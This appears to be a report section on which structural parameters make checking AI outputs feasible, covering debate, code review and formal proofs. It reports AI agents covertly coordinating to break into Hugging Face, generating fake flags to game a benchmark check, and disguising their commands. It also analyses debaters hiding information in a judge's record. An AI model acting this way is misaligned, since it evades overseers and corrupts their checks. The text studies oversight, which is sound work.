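Random checks work badly when only one detail is wrong. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two places at once. If the organizer checks one requirement at random each time, with repeats allowed, and never makes a mistake, 299 checks must pass before the risk of accepting a schedule that breaks one requirement falls below 5%. Checking all 100 in order would be quicker. The advantage of a second debater is that it can find the broken requirement and point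 to it, which leaves the organizer with one check.

These bounds also require c to hold whatever the model outputs, including answers selected to confuse the person, so an average error rate from ordinary use would not establish that c holds. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with a second language model in place of the person, so their results don't show how large c is. The answers that the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

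### A correct verdict from a slanted record

Debate rewards Alice for winning, but she can often win with many different arguments. In an example from Holland and colleagues, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests the cause was neglected maintenance, which nobody asked her to establish.

In one analysis of doubly-efficient debate, Alice wants to convey a hidden bit unrelated to the verdict, so she shifts every probability she reports slightly up if the bit is 1 and slightly down if it is 0. At K = 1, shifts of less than 1/2,400 change her chance of winning by at most about 1.3 percentage points. But the judge sees a record drawn from these probabilities, and the information it reveals about the bit grows in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the shift. After several million steps, the record can reveal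 a substantial part of the bit.

The theorems measure how much the record reveals, not what the judge believes. The same freedom might let Alice suggest a false cause, misleading the judge even when the verdict is correct. Holland and colleagues mention such an objective but do not analyse it.

As a partial remedy, they let Bob object to a persistent drift as well as to single errors. The judge then compares Alice's figures with samples over a window of W steps, which reveals shifts about √W times smaller than a single-step check does. With K = 1 and a window of 10,000 steps, Alice wins less than 1% of the time if she uses shifts of 1/15,000 or more, but at least 60% of the time if she reports honestly on a true claim. The judge has to sample every step in the window, so catching smaller shifts takes more of the time that debate is meant to save.

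## Which parameters of AI oversight tasks could stay small?

In a debate, the protocol limits how much the judge reads. In most other oversight tasks, the cost of checking depends on the structure of whatever the AI system produced. A parameter that describes this structure is useful to an overseer if it passes three tests:

1. It stays small as AI systems improve.
2. The overseer can measure it cheaply before starting the check.
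3. Checking is in FPT with that parameter.

The treewidth of control-flow graphs nearly passes all three tests. Structured programs have treewidth at most 7, whether a person or an AI system writes them, and an algorithm can find a tree decomposition quickly. Courcelle's theorem then covers many questions about control flow, though not questions about the data. The number of conditions that trigger a hidden fault fails the second test.

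### Interacting agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they organized the attack. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests how well agents exploit software flaws, and OpenAI meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared message board. They sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

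These figures cover participation on only one board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used that board, and some messages went through other boards. The figures also don't measure how many agents depended on each other. There are 719,400 possible pairs among 1,200 agents, but only about 58 messages or files per agent. Much of the work passed through a few coordinators. METR estimates that one agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received tasks that originated with it.

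An overseer who must rule out everything that k interacting agents could do faces a search whose running time has k in the exponent. The investigators had an easier task because they only had to establish what the agents had done, and the time needed to read a log grows linearly with its length. This was still too much work for three people, since reading 70,000 messages at one minute each would take one person 29 working weeks. The transcripts of individual agents were also extremely long, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents".

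The number of interacting agents is also hard to measure. Each agent was meant to work alone, so this number should have been one. But the agents installed software from the same package repository, where they could see traces of each other's activity, and they left messages by creating directories in its cache. An overseer who counted only the permitted channels between agents would have found none and missed this interaction.

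Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. The figure doesn't measure how many of them interact. If their tasks are unrelated, checking them means repeating a small check 30,000 times, which is much easier than checking one system with 30,000 components.

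### The size of a code change

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work, and the port took 11 days. In a passage quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, he says the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and estimates that a small team would have needed a year.

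The line count measures how much code there was to translate, not how much of the result anyone read or how many parts depend on each other. A person who reads 500 lines an hour would need 27 working weeks to read that much code. A port is easier to check than a new program of the same size, because reviewers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. According to Willison (2026), the project used trial runs and adversarial review.

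The number of lines in a change is easy to count, but a small change can still be hard to check. Suppose a program contains a large component that is switched off, and a one-line change switches it on. To determine whether the program can now reach a forbidden state, an overseer has to analyse the whole component. If the component is a product of finite-state parts, this problem is PSPACE-complete even for a one-line change, so checking parameterized by the size of the change is not even in XP unless P = PSPACE.

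### How much people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it takes effect. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times.

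| Pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Median number of lines changed | 35 | 61 |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. These figures imply that the number of pull requests without a human comment roughly quadrupled.

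The company did not undo a larger share of its changes, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure misses unnoticed defects, and the study covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI. The study also doesn't count dependencies between parts of the code. The closest figure is the number of files per pull request, which stayed the same even as the number of lines nearly doubled.

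Open-source projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of code from 224 organizations that work on AI, found that someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was 8.1 percentage points lower at the median, but weighting the results by contributor removes this gap. Among "fleet operators", a group with especially heavy automation, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024 and later fell below 30%.

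Automated review does not necessarily save reviewers work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no support for the idea that automated review removes the difficulties caused by the volume of AI-written code. In the survey, 89% said they check whether AI comments on the code they review are valid. AI-written code can also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds, but AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

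The Decoder reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If review takes a fifth of a project's time and nobody can speed it up, the project can become at most five times as fast, however quickly AI writes the code.

People have little time, so the number of human judgments stays small whether or not it is enough. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most urgent cases to people. If 1% of the flagged transcripts contained a serious problem, people would see at most 5% of those 1,000 transcripts. The figure of 50 is a limit on human work and is little evidence of how hard the transcripts are to check.

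### Short specifications and deep proofs

An overseer who writes the specification can keep it short, and its length is easy to measure. Checking an LTL formula against a complete list of a system's states is in FPT when the parameter is the formula's length, but evaluating first-order queries on arbitrary databases is probably not in FPT when the parameter is the query's length.

A short specification can also leave out what matters. In ExploitGym, each agent must submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that the agent has broken into its target. A program can compare it with the correct flag almost instantly. But within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to generate flags without breaking in. They expected a model to also check their transcripts for how they had obtained the flag. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so submitting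 a generated flag would have worked.

The specification for the Bun port, "the new program behaves like the old one", is one sentence, but it isn't really short because it refers to 535,496 lines of code.

Proof depth is unlikely to stay small, because mathematicians keep building on earlier results. A program can easily compute the depth of a formal proof, but depth does not determine how much computation checking takes. For a proof with missing steps, the longest gap matters more than depth, but the overseer can't measure it in advance.

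### A change to twenty modules

The number of interactions between parts is a more promising parameter. Suppose an AI system proposes a change to 20 modules, and a reviewer checks them one at a time. Each dependency between two modules carries one yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone has validated an input. For each module, the reviewer considers every combination of facts on its dependencies and notes which are possible and which cause a fault. A program then looks for a combination that is possible for all 20 modules together and causes a fault in at least one.

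A module with w dependencies has 2^w combinations. If each takes a minute to review and every module has the same number of dependencies, the reviewer's work grows like this:

| Dependencies per module | Dependencies in total | Combinations to review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 40 | 320 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 60 | 1,280 | 21 |
| 8 | 80 | 5,120 | 85 |
| 10 | 100 | 20,480 | 341 |

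Review takes 256 times as long when each module has five times as many dependencies, but only twice as long when there are twice as many modules with the same number of dependencies each.

A system with few dependencies in total can still take a long time to review. If 19 modules each connect only to the twentieth, there are just 19 dependencies, but the central module has 2^19 combinations, which would take over four years of full-time work to review. An overseer should therefore limit the number of dependencies per module. With a limit of four, the author could replace the central module with nine smaller ones arranged as a tree, and the whole review would take about three hours. This works if the central module only has to confirm that all 19 others succeeded, because each smaller module then only needs to pass on whether everything below it succeeded.

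The overseer has to limit both the number of facts per module, w, and the treewidth t of the graph that joins dependent modules. Limiting w alone is not enough, because an author could cut any finite computation into logic gates with three connections each. Each gate would take only eight minutes to review, but the program would then have to find a faulty combination that fits all the gates at once, which is as hard as satisfiability. If the treewidth is at most t, the graph has a tree decomposition whose bags contain at most t+1 modules each, so the program has to consider at most 2^(w(t+1)) combinations per bag. For w = 4 and t = 2, that is 4,096. Checking is in FPT when w and t together are the parameter.

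The author can reduce the work further by promising that certain facts always hold, as in assume-guarantee reasoning. If promises settle six of the eight facts at each module, four combinations remain instead of 256. The reviewer still has to confirm that the promises hold for each module, and the promises must not depend on each other in a circle.

If people can closely review only ten modules, choosing them so that every dependency has a reviewed module on at least one end is vertex cover with k = 10. A search-tree algorithm solves this quickly.

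### Who controls the parameter?

An AI system that writes code also decides how the parts depend on each other. It may produce a tangled design because nobody rewarded it for a simple one, or because it is hiding something. It may also interfere with the measurement. The agents in the Hugging Face incident found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such substitutions, all on a small scale. An overseer should therefore measure the code or proof directly and not rely on records the system can alter.

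The overseer can then reject anything above a fixed limit. A program can enforce this limit for formal proofs and declared dependencies. Undeclared dependencies, such as when two modules communicate through a shared file, are harder to catch. The overseer would have to block them, which OpenAI tried and failed to do with its agents.

Limits also exclude some good outputs or make them longer. For example, the proof that we can reach n+2^30 from n uses 30 lemmas of two steps each. If an overseer allows only ten layers, each lemma has to use the one before it eight times, and the proof grows only from 60 steps to 80. With three layers it needs 3,072 steps, and with one layer it needs over a billion, too many for the proof to be useful.

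Limiting how much data can pass through an interface between modules can reduce accuracy. Suppose two modules each hold a 40-bit code, and a change to the software must add a check that the codes match. If one module sends the other fewer than 40 bits, at least two different codes produce the same message, so the receiver can't always tell whether the codes match. With a limit of four bits, the modules could compare random four-bit fingerprints of their codes, but they would miss about one mismatch in 16.

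### What checkable answers cost

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models to give answers that a weaker system can check. They began by training a model on grade-school maths problems and rewarding it only for correct answers. The model got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

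They then trained the model against a much smaller verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The large model was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a helpful prover and with incorrect ones when it played a sneaky prover. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions. By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those from before training, and the model solved substantially more problems.

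*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that a model trained for legibility had an accuracy of 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss the "legibility tax".

Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poorly chosen training settings may explain both problems.

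Kim and Lee avoided most of the tax on accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to find correct answers, and a translator rewrites its solutions so that a verifier can check them, without changing the answers. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were right. A single model trained with the older method got 22.3%, though Kim and Lee point out that this may be partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They used small models from 2023 and 2024 and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

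Both experiments reward solutions for convincing a verifier and set no limit on depth or dependencies, so they don't measure what would be lost by imposing one. But they suggest that an AI system could search for an answer without restrictions and then rewrite it to meet the overseer's limits, if such a version exists.

Without such training, more capable models may not become easier to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) compared 12 models by how much their written reasoning helps weaker models. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for helping weaker models, while QwQ ranked highly with an accuracy of 51%. Reward models score answers during training, and their scores barely depended on this kind of legibility once the comparison controlled for accuracy. However, reasoning that helps a weaker model may not help a person.

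### The six candidates compared

| Parameter | Does it stay small? | Is it cheap to measure? | Is checking in FPT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the specification | Yes, if the overseer can state the goal briefly | Yes, including any definitions it uses | For LTL on a listed system, but probably not for first-order queries in general |
| Proof depth | Probably not | Yes, for formal proofs | Complete formal proofs are easy to check at any depth if they need little computation; depth does not limit the cost of filling gaps |
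| Number of interacting agents | Only if isolation works | Only for known channels | Probably not, with this parameter alone |
| Interactions between parts | Only if the overseer enforces limits | Yes, for declared dependencies | Yes, with dependencies per module and treewidth together, if each dependency carries one yes-or-no fact |
| Size of a code change | No sign of it so far | Yes | No, unless P = PSPACE, because even one line can be hard |
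| Number of human judgments | Yes, because people have limited time | Yes | Does not apply, because it measures the overseer's effort and not the structure of the output |

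## Is small-parameter tractability a better model of feasible checking than polynomial time?

A reviewer who needs a minute per combination can check 20 modules in about five hours if each has four dependencies, but needs 341 hours if each has ten. Two models of feasible checking could explain such differences. Under the polynomial model, a check is feasible if it takes time polynomial in its input size, and under the parameter model, if it is in FPT for some parameter that is small in practice.

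Every problem in P is also in FPT, whatever the parameter, because f can be a constant. Some NP-hard problems are also feasible under the parameter model when k is small. Finding a clique of k vertices takes polynomial time for any fixed k, so each of these tasks is feasible under the polynomial model, but the family as a whole is not feasible under the parameter model because the exponent grows with k.

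### What a parameter adds

LTL checking and first-order query evaluation are both PSPACE-complete, and both take polynomial time when the formula or query is fixed, so polynomial time doesn't distinguish them. But adding a symbol to an LTL formula at most doubles the bound on the running time, while adding a variable to a query can multiply the bound by n, the size of the database.

Asking the AI system for a certificate, as a defender of the polynomial model might suggest, doesn't always make checking feasible for a person. The overseer can check a certificate in time roughly proportional to its length, but that length may depend on k. A failed search tree proving that a graph has no vertex cover of size k can have 1,024 leaves at k = 10 and about 10^12 at k = 40, which is too many for a person to read.

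An overseer can also use parameterized analysis to decide what to restrict. *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, by van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, looks for restrictions that would make intractable theories of human thought tractable. Its example is a theory of how people draw analogies by matching the structure of two situations. *Augmenting Tractable Fragments of Abstract Argumentation* (2011) takes a network of conflicting arguments and uses its distance from an easily evaluated form as the parameter. An overseer of code could similarly let a design break a simple rule in at most k places.

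### Objections to the parameter model

In Courcelle's theorem, the factor f(k) can be a tower of exponentials, so being in FPT does not guarantee a usable algorithm. *A Note On Tractability and AI* replies that most known FPT problems have reasonable growth in k, and it counts even 2^O(k) as effective when k is guaranteed to be small. The constant hidden in O(k) still matters, since 2^(10k) is about 10^15 at k = 5. A claim of feasibility should therefore include f and the expected values of k. The polynomial-time model needs a similar qualification, because it counts n^100 as feasible.

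A more serious worry is that someone can choose the parameter after seeing how long the check took, since some feature of the input was probably small if the check was fast and large if it was slow. Locality in railway networks became a convincing explanation only once researchers had tested it on artificial networks. The polynomial model is less open to this abuse because people mostly agree on how to measure input length.

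Some useful methods take n^k time, which the parameter model classes as infeasible. For example, searching the global states of three components is practical even if each has 1,000 states. *Augmenting Tractable Fragments of Abstract Argumentation* puts problems solvable in n^k time in a category of their own, between FPT and problems that are already hard at a fixed k. Since FPT does not mark the boundary of what is feasible, this objection succeeds against the model as stated, but it doesn't refute the broader claim that an overseer should track k and n separately.

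Both models also measure an algorithm's running time on its slowest input, although many problems that are hard in the worst case are easy on typical inputs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) defends worst-case standards for safety, arguing that alignment research must bound the worst outcomes, whereas mainstream AI research optimizes average performance. It therefore treats the 0.1% of cases that a system fails as more informative than a score of 99.9%.

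That argument applies to the outputs an overseer accepts, not to the time each check takes. If an overseer rejects every output that takes longer than an hour to check, slow checks never cause the overseer to accept a bad one. The overseer loses some good outputs, and an AI system could deliberately cause delays by producing outputs that are slow to check. But if most useful outputs pass in time, a very long worst-case running time may be tolerable.

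Finally, polynomial-time algorithms are easier to combine than FPT algorithms. If one program takes n² steps and a second takes m³ steps on an input of length m, running the second on the first's output takes at most about n⁶ steps. Two FPT algorithms combine this way only if the first one's output also has a small parameter. Combining two simple counters, for example, can raise the treewidth of the state graph from 1 to 1,000. So an overseer who has measured the parameter of each part may not know the parameter of the whole.

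This makes the parameter model harder to use, but the difficulty is real, and the polynomial model only moves it into n, because two lists of 1,000 states become one combined list of a million.

### The same dispute about human minds

Cognitive scientists have argued over the same two models. Many of their theories describe a mental capacity as a function, for example from a visual scene to the objects in it. The tractable cognition thesis holds that people can only have capacities whose functions are tractable, because brains have limited time and resources. Christopher Cherniak, John Tsotsos, Hector Levesque and Marcello Frixione took "tractable" to mean polynomial time, according to *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023). This version is known as the P-Cognition thesis.

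In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argued that the P-Cognition thesis may exclude true theories. A function can be NP-hard solely because of inputs with a large parameter, which people may rarely meet or may handle badly. She proposed the FPT-Cognition thesis instead, which requires cognitive functions to be in FPT for parameters that are small in practice. In an abstract for the University of Groningen's *Grolog/AI event* (2014), she called P-Cognition "overly restrictive" and promised to rebut objections to the tractable cognition thesis.

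One common objection is that the brain works in parallel. It has about 86 billion neurons, or roughly 2^36. Even if each were a separate processor, they would raise the manageable k for a 2^k algorithm by only about 36, without changing how the time grows. Another objection is that people use shortcuts and don't compute the function exactly. But then a theory should describe the function the shortcuts do compute, and that function has to be tractable too.

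The empirical record is mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews work on learning categories, understanding language and reasoning about other people. FPT-Cognition fits several cases where P-Cognition fails, but in one case of social reasoning, the difficulty people experienced did not match computational complexity. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016) applies parameterized complexity to a model of how people reason about what others know and believe.

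FPT-Cognition's better fit is also weaker evidence than it seems. Every polynomial-time function is in FPT, so FPT-Cognition fits every case that P-Cognition fits and can fit others too. Those additional cases count for more if the researchers specified the parameter before they measured how people performed.

### When the checker is a person

*A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (2025) distinguishes how fast computing time grows from whether a computation finishes in time for the task. For a human overseer the second limit arrives very early. Suppose a person makes one judgment a minute and a computer takes a billion steps a second. In a 40-hour week they can handle cases up to these sizes:

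| Steps needed | Person | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| n | n = 2,400 | n = 1.4×10^14 |
| n² | n = 48 | n = 12 million |
| n³ | n = 13 | n = 52,000 |
| 2^k | k = 11 | k = 47 |

Replacing the computer with a person cuts the largest n a quadratic check can handle by a factor of 250,000, but cuts the largest feasible k by a factor of only about four. Comparing every pair of paragraphs in an n-paragraph report takes about n²/2 judgments, so a person can't finish within the week if the report has 70 or more paragraphs. The time a human check takes therefore has to grow nearly linearly with n, which polynomial time does not guarantee, and k has to be small.

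However, the results about cognition may not carry over to oversight. In everyday life, people mostly deal with situations that nobody designed to confuse them. An AI system determines the structure of its output, so a parameter that is small in everyday reasoning may be large in the output a person has to check.

### Tasks without a specification

Paul Christiano, who co-proposed debate, is generally optimistic that people can verify work they delegate. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, disagrees. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. He expects the same of alignment research delegated to AI.

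In the discussion below the post, Wentworth claims that most real-world problems lie outside NP, and gives four examples:

- He can't write down a formal test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for his long-term values, so he couldn't check a proof of it either.
- If a product needs 100 workers to do their parts correctly and then fails, a worker may be unable to tell afterwards whether his own part was at fault.
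- A single biology paper doesn't contain enough information to establish that its result is correct.
- Stating formally what a piece of C code should do can take as much work as writing the code.

One commenter replied that these difficulties are conceptual rather than algorithmic. Another pointed out that complexity classes contain only formal problems. Picking the best refrigerator is not a problem in this sense, because nobody can describe even a slow program that does it. Such a program is easy to describe for counting the satisfying assignments of a formula, even though that problem is probably outside NP.

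This reply is correct about the terminology, but Wentworth's practical point still holds. Both models assume that the overseer has a specification and enough information to apply it. The overseer has no specification for the refrigerator and not enough information to check the biology paper, and a small parameter doesn't supply what is missing in either case. The C code is different because somebody could write the specification, though it would take work.

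Other commenters doubted that the overseer needs the best option. A buyer with only an hour just has to choose something that improves on what they have, even if a year of research would reveal a better choice. A code reviewer can also send back anything too hard to follow. The dangerous outputs are then the ones the reviewer feels sure about but has misunderstood, and neither model of computing time measures how common those are.

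Even with a clear specification, an object can be easier to generate than to verify. Multiplying two 300-digit primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. Whoever multiplied the primes can solve this by providing them as a certificate. No one knows what the corresponding certificate would be for the refrigerator.

### Learning instead of computing

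Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think theories of debate should not start from their usual assumption that an AI system can solve problems too hard for its judge to compute. Any physical computer, however intelligent, is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. If a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to do so, it has probably learned something about the cases nature produces.

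They therefore model debate as a learning process. In each round, the debaters receive a question, one proposes an answer, and they exchange arguments. They then learn the judge's verdict but never the true answer. At the start, the debaters know only a set of rules that contains the judge's rule. The measure of success is how many wrong answers they propose before they have learned enough.

In some cases, debaters who cooperate can learn the right answers after a constant number of mistakes, while debaters who oppose each other can never learn them. Errors by the judge can also multiply the learner's mistakes. For every constant d above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem that the best deterministic learner can learn with d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge errs in k rounds, every learner makes at least on the order of d·k mistakes. With d = 10 and k = 100, that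 is around 1,000 mistakes, compared with a bound of about 140, ignoring constants, in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly.

These results show that a fast check can be a poor training signal if it is sometimes wrong. They concern training, so they don't replace a model of how long it takes to check a finished output. The argument about nature is also compatible with a parameterized model, because the regularity that a system has learned might be a small parameter, such as locality in a railway network. But if the regularity is a pattern that nobody can name or measure, the overseer can't use it to predict how long checking will take.

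### Do recent impossibility claims rule out verification?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that verifying the safety of a capable AI system is coNP-complete, as hard as showing that a formula is true for every setting of its variables. The proof turns a formula with m variables into a system that reads m bits and acts safely exactly when they make the formula true. If the formula is false for even one setting, the system is unsafe on at least a fraction 2^−m of its inputs, so the hardness result holds for any tolerated error rate below 2^−m.

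Limiting m avoids the result, since an overseer can test all 2^m inputs when m is small. An appendix by Yao also gives a threshold on m below which verification is in P. But a prompt of 1,000 characters has about 8,000 bits, so m is not small for language models. Other parameters may be small. A formula whose graph has small treewidth is easy to check even with thousands of variables, and so is a neural network with few unstable neurons.

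Yao also argues that powerful systems need an error rate of at most 10^−9. The proof does not support Yao's claim that this requirement falls in the intractable region once a system is complex enough. From m = 30 upward, 2^−m is below 10^−9, so the theorem does not cover that tolerance. At m = 29 it does, but the overseer can test all 537 million inputs. For larger m, three billion random tests would have a 95% chance of revealing an error rate of 10^−9, although they offer little protection against inputs an attacker chooses.

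Another of his theorems states that the weights of robustly safe networks have measure zero, so randomly chosen weights almost never give a safe network. The proof assumes that the safety margin changes continuously with the weights. But if it does, any network whose margin exceeds the requirement stays safe under all sufficiently small changes to its weights, which contradicts the theorem if even one such network exists.

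In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers systems that can run any program and rewrite themselves. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have it or none do. Gumbau Mezquita extends this result to self-modification and shows that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every system whether its next change will preserve safety.

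Limiting a system's memory avoids undecidability because the system then has finitely many states. Limiting only the length of its code is not enough, because a short program can run longer programs that it reads as data. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an overseer can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, although this may be PSPACE-hard. It remains undecidable whether a property holds for every possible finite configuration. An overseer who controls the hardware needs an answer only for the configurations in use, and can pause the system after each change to check it again.

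He lists several ways to restrict a system, each with a drawback. If the system must prove that an action is safe before taking it, it can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. If it may plan only k steps ahead, it can't consider later consequences. Proof length and planning horizon are both parameters that an overseer can set.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that an adequate supervisor would itself have to be a general AI system, and so would need its own supervisor. But Lean's kernel, which does not rewrite itself, can check a proof about a program far more complicated than the kernel. His theorem that every trustworthy bounded verifier can be fooled covers only verifiers that observe behaviour on finitely many inputs, not those that read the code or a proof about it.

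*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites others' proofs that LTL checking is PSPACE-complete, that verifying simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete and, more recently, that verifying a simplified kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete. Großmann concedes that these are worst-case results and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. LTL checking is a standard example of a problem that becomes tractable when a parameter, in this case the length of the formula, is small.

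Two of his other arguments don't depend on computational hardness. One is that rare failures add up, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times in a billion. A small parameter makes an exact check feasible, but it doesn't remove errors that the specification misses. The other is that aligned agents can form a group that behaves badly. The parameter model can cover part of this, because the computation needed to check a group depends on how its members interact, but only if someone has specified what the group must not do.

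### What would decide between the models

An experiment could compare the models by changing size and structure separately. Suppose reviewers check designs with n modules of equal length, each with k dependencies, starting at n = 20 and k = 4. The models predict these changes in the time they need:

| If checking time grows as | Twice as many modules | One more dependency per module |
|---|---|---|
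| n | 2 times | No change |
| n² | 4 times | No change |
| 2^k·n | 2 times | 2 times |
| n^k | 16 times | 20 times |

The researchers would have to choose the parameter before the reviewers start and test the prediction on new designs. The company whose pull requests nearly doubled in length can't provide this test, because its reviewers also began approving more changes without commenting.

If AI systems routinely supplied complete formal proofs of manageable length, that would support the polynomial model, because a proof's length would then predict most of the time needed to check it. Most of the main results in OpenAI's collection of 722 manuscripts had no Lean proof, so mathematicians have to fill the gaps themselves. If the length of the longest gap predicts the time this takes better than the number of pages does, that would favour the parameter model.

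The parameter model would lose much of its value if parameters stopped being small once overseers began to rely on them. An AI system with a limit of four declared dependencies per module might learn to pass information through shared files instead. Review would then take longer or miss more faults, even though the measured parameter would still be four.
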